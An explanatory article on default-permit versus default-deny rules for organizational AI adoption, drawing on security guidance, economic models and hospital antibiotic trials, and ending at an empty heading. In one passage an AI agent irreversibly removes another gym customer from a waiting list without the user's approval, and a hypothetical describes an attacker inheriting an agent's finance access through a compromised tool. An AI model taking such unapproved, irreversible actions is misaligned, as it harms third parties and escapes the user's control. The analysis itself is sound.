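# Default-permit and default-deny rules for adopting AI inside organizations

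## What default-permit and default-deny rules are

Default-permit and default-deny rules determine whether staff may use an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, or use it in a particular way, when nobody with authority has ruled on it yet. A default-permit rule lets staff go ahead unless someone with authority has prohibited it, while a default-deny rule makes them wait until it has been approved. Any organization whose staff can open a chatbot in a web browser has one of these rules, even if it is unwritten. An employer that has issued no policy and blocked no websites has in effect chosen default-permit.

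The distinction comes from computer security. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three lists of software. A whitelist holds programs that an organization has authorized, a blacklist holds those it has linked to malicious activity, and a graylist holds those not yet established as harmless or harmful. Under either rule, whitelisted programs run and blacklisted ones do not, so the choice of rule matters only for the graylist. Default-permit lets graylisted programs run, as antivirus software does, and default-deny blocks them, as whitelisting software does. With AI the graylist keeps growing, partly because suppliers add AI features to search engines and office software without telling users. The Digital Transformation Agency raises this problem in *Managing access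 to public generative AI tools*, its guidance for Australian government bodies.

The rules differ in who has to act and who has to provide evidence. Under default-deny, a caseworker who wants a tool must ask for it and show that it is safe enough. If the approving office is busy, loses the form or can't decide, the tool stays forbidden. Under default-permit, staff may use the tool until an objector, such as a security officer or lawyer, learns that they are using it, gathers evidence of harm and persuades someone to forbid it. The type of rule therefore depends on what happens when no one replies. If an applicant may proceed when the office hasn't replied within ten days, the office is running a default-permit rule with a waiting period, even if it calls this an approval process.

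A default-deny rule requires a tool to be approved before use begins, while a default-permit rule relies on a later review by someone with the power to change or stop its use. Organizations can combine the two checks, but many that believe they are strict approve a tool once and never review it again. The opposite failure is to refuse every tool and offer no working way to request one. NIST's glossary entry on "default deny all or allow by exception" rules this out by also calling for a "clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions".

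### Three levels at which an organization sets a default

An organization chooses between default-permit and default-deny separately for the products it buys or connects, what staff may do with them, and what an AI agent may do without asking.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs uses a default-deny rule with a list of exceptions for AI products. Government bodies may give staff access to products from OpenAI and Anthropic without a further check for foreign ownership, control or influence, because the department has already given its assurance. They must assess almost every other provider before allowing access.

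An organization that permits an AI product must still decide what staff may do with it. On this question, the Digital Transformation Agency leans toward permission. It recommends a "default posture of enabling where appropriate" for public chatbots, for information classified no higher than OFFICIAL, the ordinary grade of government business. Agencies may still refuse, according to the announcement of the guidance (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

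The agent level is newer. An AI agent takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can sort the agent's actions under allow, ask and deny rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks deny rules first, so they always override allow rules. Mistakes at this level can be hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it.

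Requiring human approval helps only if the person reads the request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. The 3% rate may mean that most single requests are harmless. It may also mean that people approve them out of habit, in which case a default-deny rule works as default-permit in practice.

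People also mistake approval at one level for approval at another, or old approval for current approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical example. A firm lets an agent handle purchasing, grants it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every entry.

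### Common mixtures

Few organizations apply either rule bare. Most use some version of the following.

- **A list of approved tools** is default-deny with the exceptions written down. In 2023 Australia's Department of Home Affairs blocked open access to ChatGPT and allowed experiments case by case, as iTnews reported in *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*.
- **A list of banned tools** is default-permit with the exceptions written down. Check Point's *Control Policy Framework*, a manual for software that enforces such lists, recommends it where staff already use AI widely and the firm wants little disruption.
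- **Tiers by risk** apply a different default to different uses. At Australia's Department of Finance the sensitivity of the data decides which tool staff may use, and public chatbots may receive only unofficial and non-sensitive official information, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.
- **A time-limited pilot** permits a use for a small group until a set date. The default then returns in the form of a question about what happens on the day after the pilot ends if nobody has decided.

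An organization can also enforce a default-deny rule with a default-permit block. In 2024 the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria ordered a government department to forbid its child protection staff to use any web-based AI text tool. The accompanying technical block, however, covered only fifteen named tools, including the writing aid Grammarly, so staff could still reach a new tool, though forbidden, until somebody noticed it. A list of blocked tools needs updating for as long as the ban lasts, so the regulator also required the department to scan regularly for new tools and to maintain both the block and the scanning until 5 November 2026.

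### One agency, four harms

Suppose a government agency decides benefit claims, and its caseworkers want a chatbot to summarize the long files they read. The agency could make a false approval, which lets through something that does more harm than good, or a false rejection, which blocks or delays something that would have done more good than harm. A stricter rule usually reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, a tradeoff that economists have modelled formally. How worthwhile a stricter rule is depends on the potential harm.

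Under default-permit, a caseworker can paste a claimant's file into a public chatbot on the first morning. Later review may prevent a second leak, but it cannot undo the first. Prior approval works well against data leaks because, before anyone uses the tool, the approver can learn from the contract and settings where the text goes and who may keep it.

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a very similar case, in which a worker entered names and risk assessments into ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court. The department had no rule about such tools and no technical controls blocking them. According to the regulator, OpenAI now holds the information and can decide how it is further used.

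The second harm is an invented fact in a decision letter. The summary lists a working spouse the claimant does not have, and the agency refuses the claim. The claimant may spot the error the day the letter arrives but cannot switch the tool off. Detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and its recognition by someone able to stop it, and here it lasts until an appeal reaches an official who connects the mistake with the chatbot. In the Victorian case, the draft described a toy connected with the alleged abuse as evidence of good parenting. A legal officer noticed signs of AI drafting about a week after the report had gone to court, which is quick, and the error did not change the outcome. But the department then reviewed a year of cases from the same work unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. Nobody had raised the alarm over those at the time.

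Requiring approval first gives an organization a chance to measure how often a tool gets things wrong. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, piloted a tool that summarizes asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists read every summary in the pilot before decision-makers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris answered a question in Parliament about how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), mentioned the duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and feedback arrangements still in preparation, but not specialists reading each summary first. Asylum seekers are badly placed to catch errors because they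 do not see the summaries and, as far as the lawyers behind an opinion reported by the Electronic Immigration Network understand, are not told that the Home Office uses AI on their claims.

A slow bias against one group of claimants is harder to see than either of these because it is a latent harm, one that appears late or is spread so thinly that no single user notices it. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had four AI models summarize both versions. Llama 3, a 2024 Meta model, treated men and women alike. Gemma, a Google model from the same year, described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. A caseworker reading one Gemma summary would have no reason to object to it. Rickman did not test whether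 the difference changes the care people receive, but it plausibly could, because councils allocate care by need.

Default-permit would probably leave such a bias in place for years. Default-deny catches it only if the approver runs a paired test like Rickman's, and an ordinary pilot can't replace that test. In its pilot, the Home Office logged 334 cases with its summary tool and 95 without. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group fully. The paired test needs only old files and some computing time, not live claimants, so it is easy to require before approval.

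The fourth harm is the work lost if the agency refuses the tool. Decision-makers with the Home Office tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case, a saving of 32%. The figure is rough because the times are self-reported and the offices were not chosen to be representative. At 10,000 cases a year, the saving would be about 3,800 hours, roughly the working year of two people. The second round of the pilot ended in October 2024, eighteen months before the tool went into operation. How much of that delay was false rejection depends on what the department did during it, since the evaluation had advised fixing the tool's limitations first. Lost hours are also a latent harm, because each caseworker loses a few minutes at a time and a claimant who waits an extra week never learns that a refused software request was part of the reason.

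### The argument for each rule

Security practitioners who favor deny by default argue that a list of banned tools can contain only dangers that someone has already recognized. Sedgewick and colleagues judge whitelisting much better than antivirus software at stopping unknown malware. The leaflet *Application Whitelisting Trifold* describes the benefit as limiting exposure to "only security risks that the organization has chosen to accept". There is also an old argument that mistakes are easier to notice under deny by default. Someone wrongly refused permission complains the same day, whereas something wrongly allowed by a system of prohibitions may never be noticed because ordinary work carries on.

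The six cyber security agencies go further for agents. They want organizations to refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, restrict tools to an approved list, require human approval before high-impact actions, and widen autonomy in stages. Until standards mature, they advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The usual complaint is that building permissions up from nothing takes too long. In *The Design Principle That Could Make or Break Enterprise AI Adoption*, Walker (2026) reports that managers at ServiceNow and NVIDIA disagree, saying that careful permissions are what make AI workable at scale. Both companies sell software for managing AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

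Critics of default-deny rules argue that refusing AI use does not stop it. In *The Framework of No*, Lee, chief AI officer of the security training body SANS, argues that staff under pressure to produce will turn to personal accounts if their employer refuses, and that the employer then loses both oversight and the chance to teach them. The result is shadow AI, meaning AI used for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. Another SANS Institute page defines the framework of no as "the deny-by-default policy that creates shadow AI". The Digital Transformation Agency makes the same point about restrictive policies, and adds that staff need hands-on experience to become competent. Lee proposes bringing existing use into the open and securing it there, rather than allowing unrestricted use.

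I think both cases are weaker than their advocates make them sound. The malware comparison makes default-deny look better than it is, because an unknown program on a government computer is rarely useful, while an unapproved chatbot may be saving somebody an hour a day. Even Sedgewick and colleagues, who recommend whitelisting most strongly for high-risk settings, warn that it may need dedicated staff. Lee mostly criticizes approval offices that never answer, such as one that in September still had requests pending from April. A quick office would resolve much of that complaint. There was no ban for the Victorian worker to evade, but permission alone did not bring the use into the open. Nearly 900 of the department's staff, almost 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in six months, and even after it issued guidance, the regulator found that the department had almost no view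 of what they did there.

Evidence on how much use a refusal prevents, and on how many harms each kind of check finds, would settle the matter. Much of it has to come from hospitals, medicines and consumer products, where people have used both rules for far longer than anyone has used a chatbot at work. The agency's story suggests four questions to ask of this evidence. Which harms do people catch under each rule, and which do they miss? How soon do they catch them? Who catches them: an approver, a colleague, a regulator, or the person harmed? And how much useful work does the organization give up in exchange?

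## Economic models of approval, learning and withdrawal

When an organization screens projects, economists see a tradeoff between approving bad projects and rejecting good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, and in a polyarchy it goes ahead if any one of them does. An organization that requires approval from its security, legal and privacy offices is a hierarchy, while one that lets any team start using any tool is close to a polyarchy, with every team as a reviewer.

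### How many people have to say yes

Suppose two reviewers judge each AI tool an agency considers. Each reviewer approves a good tool, meaning one that would do more good than harm, with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and the reviewers err independently. If both must approve, a good tool passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, a tool fails only when both reviewers reject it, so a good tool passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

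| Rule | Good tools admitted, of 50 | Bad tools admitted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers must both approve | 32 | 4.5 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 40 | 15 |
| Either of two reviewers may approve | 48 | 25.5 |
| Two of three reviewers must approve | 44.8 | 10.8 |

Relaxing the rule from "both" to "either" admits 16 more good tools and 21 more bad ones. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of a good tool is more than about 1.3 times the harm of a bad one. If only 20 of the 100 tools were good, the looser rule would admit about 6 more good tools and 34 more bad ones, so the benefit would have to be more than five times the harm.

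A committee that needs two votes out of three approves fewer bad proposals and rejects fewer good ones than a lone reviewer. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) makes the general point that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly as long as their judgment was better than random. Because reviewing costs money, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best committee size and the best number of votes to require.

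These models assume that every reviewer gives an answer, but real reviewers often don't. Suppose each of the two reviewers assesses only half the tools. Under default-deny, where both must approve and silence counts as a refusal, 16% of good tools and 2% of bad ones pass. Under default-permit, where a tool stays unless one of them objects, 81% of good tools and 42% of bad ones stay. If both reviewers had always answered, 64% of good tools and 9% of bad ones would have passed under either rule, although under default-permit the rejected tools might have done some harm before anyone removed them. In this example, the whole gap between the rules is due to missing answers, so hiring more reviewers narrows it.

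*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested the theory on 609 US mutual funds. Funds disclose their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see both what a fund bought and what it passed over. Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to find out how each fund decided what to buy. Of the funds, 324 had a single manager, 233 required agreement among several managers, and 52 had several managers who each bought independently. The 609 funds made 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007.

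A fund made a false approval when it bought a stock that then did worse than the average of the stocks it could have bought, and a false rejection when it passed over one that did better. To make funds comparable, Csaszar scored each against 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same choices. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 for funds that required consensus. The independent-manager funds had false-rejection scores 0.15 to 0.17 lower than the consensus funds and false-approval scores 0.15 to 0.18 higher, depending on the control variables. Single-manager funds fell in between, but their difference from the consensus funds was not statistically significant.

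The effect is in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted, but it is small. Structure and the other factors together explained at most 2.4% of the variation in either error, which is perhaps unsurprising because stock prices are so hard to predict. The funds were not randomly assigned their structures, and Csaszar coded the structures from descriptions written after the trades. Missing a dollar of gain also costs a fund as much as losing a dollar, so the errors cancelled out and every type of fund did about as well overall as random picking. The two errors are not equally harmful to an organization choosing AI tools. Csaszar suggests that a typical IT department fears leaking sensitive data more than missing a useful innovation, which would favor requiring agreement.

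### Learning about harm by using the tool

An organization may have to use an AI tool to discover that it is harmful, whereas a mutual fund finds out how a stock did whether or not it bought any. Gans (2025) models the possibility that learning about AI's harms requires using it in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*.

In a two-period model, a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses chooses how widely to use AI in each period, from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability µ the AI is harmful, and full use then also causes damage d per period, where d is larger than b. Second-period results count for less, so the planner multiplies them by a discount factor δ below 1. If the AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the level of use in that period,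 so full use always reveals the harm, half use reveals it half the time, and no use never reveals it.

Take first the case where the planner can stop using AI after one period. Full use gives an expected b − µd at the start. If the AI turns out to be harmless, which has probability 1 − µ, the planner carries on and earns b again. If not, the planner stops and earns nothing. The total is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b,

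and it is positive as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 1.9 / 3.9, or about 0.49. A planner who could learn nothing would stop at b / d, or 0.33. Between those two values the planner expects to lose in the first period and goes ahead anyway, for the sake of the information. At µ = 0.45, for instance, the expected loss is 0.35 and the expected later gain is 0.495.

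If the planner cannot undo adoption, second-period use can rise but never fall. Write x for the share of use in the first period, and suppose the planner moves to full use whenever no harm has come to light. The expected total is then

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term, the value of learning, is zero at x = 0, where the planner learns nothing, and at x = 1, where the planner learns everything but can no longer act on it. It is highest at x = 1/2. The best first step is x = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b)), which reaches full adoption when µ is about 0.21 or lower.

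At µ = 1/3 the formula gives one half. The first period breaks even on average. In the second period, a harmless AI yields 1, while a harmful one loses 1 if the planner noticed in time to stay at half use and 2 if not. The plan is worth 0.15, whereas adopting fully or not at all is worth 0.

| Prior probability of harm (µ) | Best first step if the planner can reverse it | Best first step if not |
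|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.21 | Full use | Full use |
| 0.21 to 0.375 | Full use | Partial use, falling from 100% to about 41% |
| 0.375 to 0.49 | Full use | No use |
| Above 0.49 | No use | No use |

These cutoffs follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, which prints two of them differently. Its formula for the reversible limit has d − δb where the payoffs give d + δb, and would put that limit at 0.90. Its cutoff for the end of partial use is 0.42 rather than 0.375.

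The sudden drop from 41% to nothing shows that a trial can be too small to be useful. At µ = 0.375, the planner would learn so little from a trial covering less than a sixth of full use that it would refuse wider use even after a clean result. The trial would cost something and could not change the decision. Organizations run many pilots like that. The Home Office's asylum pilot came close to being one on the question of bias, because it was too small to test every nationality.

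Gans contrasts this kind of learning with "lab learning", where a test away from real use can reveal the harm. If the planner can reverse adoption, the prospect of a lab result is no reason to start early or to hold back, though it does make waiting more attractive for a doubtful tool. In the example above, adopting in order to learn is worth 0.145 at µ = 0.45. A free test that takes one period and catches at least 57% of harmful tools is worth more, because it avoids the first-period loss. Rickman's gender-swapped care records are a test of this type. Gans points out that lab tests work poorly where people change their behavior in response to the tool. For example, a test can show whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students stop trying once they all have one.

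Real-world learning reverses the precautionary argument when AI adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects more good than harm should adopt more slowly than if learning were impossible, and only a mildly pessimistic planner should adopt faster. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published for general readers by the journal Economic Policy, therefore overstates the result in claiming that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

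### Waiting for bad news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the opposite advice because it makes a different assumption about how people learn. In its model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that harmful uses come to light that outweigh its benefits. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. A planner therefore becomes more confident with each year that passes without a disaster, and adopting early provides no extra information.

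When a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back. The planner should adopt the new technology in a sector once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster that year, times the probability that the sector cannot switch back, times the lasting loss if it cannot. If a sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The case for delay therefore depends on irreversibility as well as on learning over time. This agrees with Gans's result for lab learning.

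In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage ranging from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the planner takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because damage grows with the technology's capability, while a short delay matters little when future benefits are so large. However, faster progress speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

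Most of the slowness comes from the 20-year wait. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability only from 20% to about 8%. An invented spouse in an AI summary would come to light far sooner, so the figures have little bearing on ordinary errors at work. They fit somewhat better with a harm that builds up slowly across a whole profession. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on adoption. They suggest studying the alternative in future work, since early use in a few sectors might teach people about misuse or safe use.

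Acemoglu and Lensman's result about private firms depends less on how people learn. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts too early, and the firms that adopt first may do the most damage to others. Their example is disinformation on social media, which may ruin a democracy while making money for the platform. A tax at one rate for everyone slows adoption but cannot change the order in which firms adopt. They propose a regulatory sandbox, which can change that order. Sectors with low potential damage choose freely, and the others may not use the technology until a set date. The default therefore differs by risk, and they show that some version of this rule is always better than leaving firms alone, as long as firms ignore part of the damage.

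### Testing before use and watching afterwards

An organization can test a tool before adopting it and monitor it afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models the two phases together. A planner assigns a probability to an activity being good. Before adoption, the planner can pay for tests, and each result raises or lowers that probability. After adoption, information arrives at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, but a bad activity does harm while it runs.

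The best policy has three cutoffs. The planner abandons the project if the belief falls to the lowest cutoff, adopts the activity if it rises to the highest, and keeps testing in between. After adoption, the planner withdraws the activity if the belief falls to the third cutoff, which lies between the other two. Because the cutoff for withdrawing is lower than the one for adopting, the same evidence can justify keeping a tool already in use and refusing, for now, a new one that is just as promising. An approving office that treats the two alike is probably too strict with old tools or too lax with new ones.

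Left alone, the firm in this model would adopt at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether or not the activity does harm. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies. Under liability, the firm pays while a harmful activity stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority can order the activity to stop. Under authorization, an authority controls both entry and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing before giving up.

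Which of them works best depends on how much of the benefit of a good activity goes to people other than the firm.

- If the firm captures all the benefit, liability for the full damage is enough, because the firm then faces the same gains and losses as society.
- If outsiders get a little of the benefit, the best policy sets the entry and withdrawal standards where the planner would, and adds some liability to discourage firms from testing hopeless projects for too long.
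- If outsiders get much of the benefit, liability does damage, because the firm pays for harm but earns little from success and so gives up testing too early. The authority should drop liability and set lenient standards for both entry and withdrawal.

Liability and withdrawal orders also affect testing differently, even when they would remove a product at the same moment. Liability takes money from the firm before the product is removed, so the firm tests less. If testing is cheap, the threat of a withdrawal order makes the firm test longer before entering, because a product with a stronger record at entry stays on the market longer.

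Inside an organization, the closest equivalent to liability is charging a team for the errors its tool causes. A public agency should be careful about doing this. If a summary tool works, much of the benefit goes to claimants, who get faster decisions, and little goes to the manager who approved it. Holding that manager responsible for every failure would push a sensible person to approve nothing.

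### The cost of undoing, and who looks for harm

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, allow for intermediate costs of reversal, whereas Gans considered only the extremes. In their model, a regulator can block an activity at the start, or allow it, learn its true effect from use, and then decide whether to order the firm to undo it at a cost. The regulator should block the activity at the start only if it looks harmful on average and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount.

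In a simple example, a tool is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2 points a month. The regulator learns which after one month, and the tool could then run for four more. Although it loses half a point a month on average, allowing it can be worthwhile because the regulator can remove it if it proves bad. The first month loses 0.5 points on average, and the half chance of four good months afterwards adds 2. There is also a half chance of having to remove the tool, so allowing it is worth 1.5 points minus half the removal cost, which is positive if removal costs less than 3. If removal costs between 3 and 8, refusing the tool at the start is better, but a regulator who has allowed it should still remove it if it is bad. Above 8, a bad tool stays, because removing it costs more than the harm it would do in the remaining four months. A longer period of later use, or more uncertainty about the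 effects, strengthens the case for allowing first and reviewing later.

The threat of later review can also deter a firm from starting an activity that would probably do good, because the firm expects to pay for a reversal. The regulator may then do better by promising not to look again. A firm may also make reversal expensive on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a forced breakup costlier by beginning to integrate WhatsApp's platform with its own. A team that likes its chatbot can make reversal more expensive without any bad intent, by rebuilding its forms around the tool and letting the old ones lapse. Later review does have a benefit, since firms sometimes behave better to avoid a reversal.

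Unlike the models above, *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) makes a firm divide fixed resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, so more investigation lowers the chance that the product succeeds. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale. The efficient investigator is whichever of the firm and the regulator can do the work at lower cost. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should investigate aircraft, where methods for evaluating harm are well established, and that firms should investigate digital platforms, which outsiders find hard to assess.

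In their model, if the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines those whose harm is proven, firms don't investigate, because investigation can only hurt them. If the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, a firm has a reason to investigate, unless the fine for a known harm takes all the profit. To get firms to investigate, the regulator therefore has to make some decisions that are inefficient in themselves, such as banning a product whose harm is unknown but expected to be small, or capping fines when expected harm is large. Competition for a market further reduces how much each firm investigates, although several firms together may still find out more than a monopolist would.

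Default-permit rewards a team for not looking for faults, because a caseworker who checks the chatbot's summaries and reports the mistakes may lose the chatbot. Default-deny makes the applicant produce evidence at least once, but that evidence will be thin if reporting faults honestly means losing the tool permanently. Staff have a better reason to report faults when the office responds by helping to repair them.

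### Does harm show, who bears it, and can anyone undo it?

The result depends heavily on Gans's assumption that the planner is certain to discover any harm once everyone uses the tool. If full use instead reveals a harmful tool only one time in four, then with b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9 the reversible cutoff falls from 0.49 to 0.36, barely above the 0.33 that applies when nobody learns anything. Nobody raised the alarm about the Victorian department's 100 earlier suspect cases until the department looked for them, and a bias that only a paired comparison can reveal is even harder to notice. For latent harms like these, permitting a tool in order to learn from it teaches the organization almost nothing unless it also measures the tool's results. Measurement is a separate expense, and neither default-permit nor default-deny provides it automatically.

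Under default-permit, the person who chooses the tool often bears little of the damage. A caseworker gains 23 minutes, while the claimant lives with the wrong decision. If a team in Gans's example bore only half of the damage, it would adopt up to a µ of about 0.79, well past the 0.49 that is best for everyone. If it bore a third or less, it would have no reason to hold back even if it knew the tool was harmful. Under default-deny, the staff of the approving office take the blame for a false approval and get none of the saved time, so their private cutoff is likely to be too low. It might be better to give the decision to someone who answers for both the backlog and the errors, but few organizations have such a post for software.

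Switching off an AI tool does not always undo its harm. In Gans's reversible case, damage stops when use stops. An agency can block a chatbot in minutes, which keeps its invented facts out of future letters. But blocking it cannot undo a data leak, so leaks belong with the irreversible cases even when the software is easy to remove. In those cases, the model supports prior approval or a small first step for any tool that carries a real risk. Past decisions that involved the tool fall in between, because an agency can reopen them if it recorded which decisions those were.

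Removing a tool also gets harder over time. In the first month, staff still remember how to summarize a file by hand. Two years later, some of them have never done it, and the agency may have cut posts because of the hours saved. By Ottaviani and Wickelgren's reasoning, a tool that was safe to allow on trial in the first month may turn out to be one the agency should have refused, if nobody reviewed it while it was still easy to remove. A fixed end date for a pilot helps because it forces an early decision. It also helps with a problem that none of these economic models includes, which is that a supplier can replace the AI model behind a product overnight while the product keeps its name and approval. In the economic models the technology stays the same, so a year without problems is evidence that the next year will go well.

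## Hospital trials of prior approval against later review

Hospitals have tried both prior approval and later review to manage the use of powerful antibiotics, which they call antibiotic stewardship. Under prior approval, a specialist must agree before the patient gets the first dose. Under later review, the doctor prescribes freely, and a specialist reviews the case two or three days later and advises keeping, changing or stopping the drug.

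Antibiotic overuse causes latent harm. Each course kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so a later patient may catch an infection that the usual drugs cannot treat. The doctor who overprescribed sees only a patient who recovered, and nobody could trace a later death from a resistant infection to one prescription. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 30% to 50% of antibiotic use is inappropriate. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* (Sangiorgi, Del Vecchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that resistant infections cause more than 35,000 deaths a year in the European Union.

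A doctor usually must choose an antibiotic before knowing which bacterium is responsible, because the laboratory needs time to grow it from a sample. The cautious first choice is a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria. When the results come back, the doctor can often switch to a narrower drug or stop. Before any review began at the Rome hospital that Sangiorgi and colleagues studied, 39% of prescriptions written on suspicion were inappropriate, compared with 18% of those aimed at a known target. A reviewer on day three therefore has better evidence than an approver on day one, but by then the patient has taken several doses.

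### Approval on day one, review on day three

Researchers at Johns Hopkins ran a crossover trial with four medical teams, and Anderson and colleagues describe it alongside their own trial. Two teams worked under prior approval for four months while the other two worked under later review, and then they swapped. The teams admitted about 2,700 patients under each rule and gave antibiotics to just over a quarter of them. The median patient given antibiotics had eight drug-days under prior approval and six under later review, where a day on two drugs counts as two drug-days. In both pairs, antibiotic use fell during later review and stayed roughly level during prior approval.

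At least two specialists also judged whether each treatment followed the hospital's guidelines. On day one, 34% of treatments under prior approval broke them, against 57% under later review. By day three, the figure had risen to 41% under prior approval and fallen to 36% under later review. Prior approval prevented many bad first choices, but some of the treatments it allowed were out of date two days later, when nobody had to review them. Which rule is better depends on how dangerous it is to spend two days on the wrong drug compared with taking a drug for longer than necessary.

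The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania switched from prior approval to later review for three widely used antibiotics in 2009, and its results were worse. Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, compared the 24 months before the switch with the 24 months after it, covering 55,336 patients. Under prior approval, total antibiotic use had been falling each month by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 days patients spent in the hospital. After the switch, the monthly trend was 9.65 higher, so use almost stopped falling. Patients also stayed longer.

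*Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback* (Jenkins, 2015), a commentary on the study, reports that use of broad-spectrum drugs against gram-negative bacteria, a large class, went from falling by 4.00 a month to rising by 0.80 a month. Among drugs that still needed approval after 2009, use of the other broad-spectrum antibiotics against these bacteria did not change significantly, which suggests that the switch itself mattered. But use of antifungal drugs also rose, so something else may have changed at the hospital in the same period.

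### Four hospitals that refused strict approval

Anderson and colleagues planned to compare strict prior approval with later review for three kinds of antibiotic at four community hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals refused strict approval at the outset. Their leaders believed doctors did not want restrictions on prescribing, and the hospitals would not adopt the rule without specialists constantly available.

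The researchers softened the prior-approval rule. Doctors could give the first dose without asking, and a pharmacist then had to approve the drug if it was ordered between 7 am and 6 pm on a weekday. Orders placed at other times stood without review. The softened rule was therefore closer to default-permit with a quick review than to default-deny. Each of the four hospitals used each rule for six months, two starting with one rule and two with the other.

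| | Softened approval | Review after about three days |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose cases pharmacists reviewed | 1,456 | 1,236 |
| Laboratory cultures available at the review | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Prescription judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Pharmacist advised a narrower drug or stopping | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Doctor followed all the advice | 64.1% | 53.5% |
| Total antibiotic use compared with a year earlier | No significant change | Down 4% |

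Pharmacists found twice as many inappropriate prescriptions on day three, probably in large part because culture results were back. A prescription can be reasonable when written but inappropriate by day three, so the 41.0% does not measure how many mistakes an approver would have missed. The pharmacists also judged their own cases, with no second opinion. Doctors were less willing to follow advice on day three, perhaps because many patients were already improving on the original drug.

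Of the 80 doctors who answered the question, 25 (31%) had at least once chosen an antibiotic outside the three kinds to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. The share was 26% under softened approval and 38% under later review, but with so few answers the difference could easily be chance. Only about half of the doctors responded to the survey. Still, any check that covers only some drugs seems to push some prescribing onto the others. The *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* warn that approval without feedback may do this and so encourage different kinds of resistance.

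### How many cases a reviewer can reach

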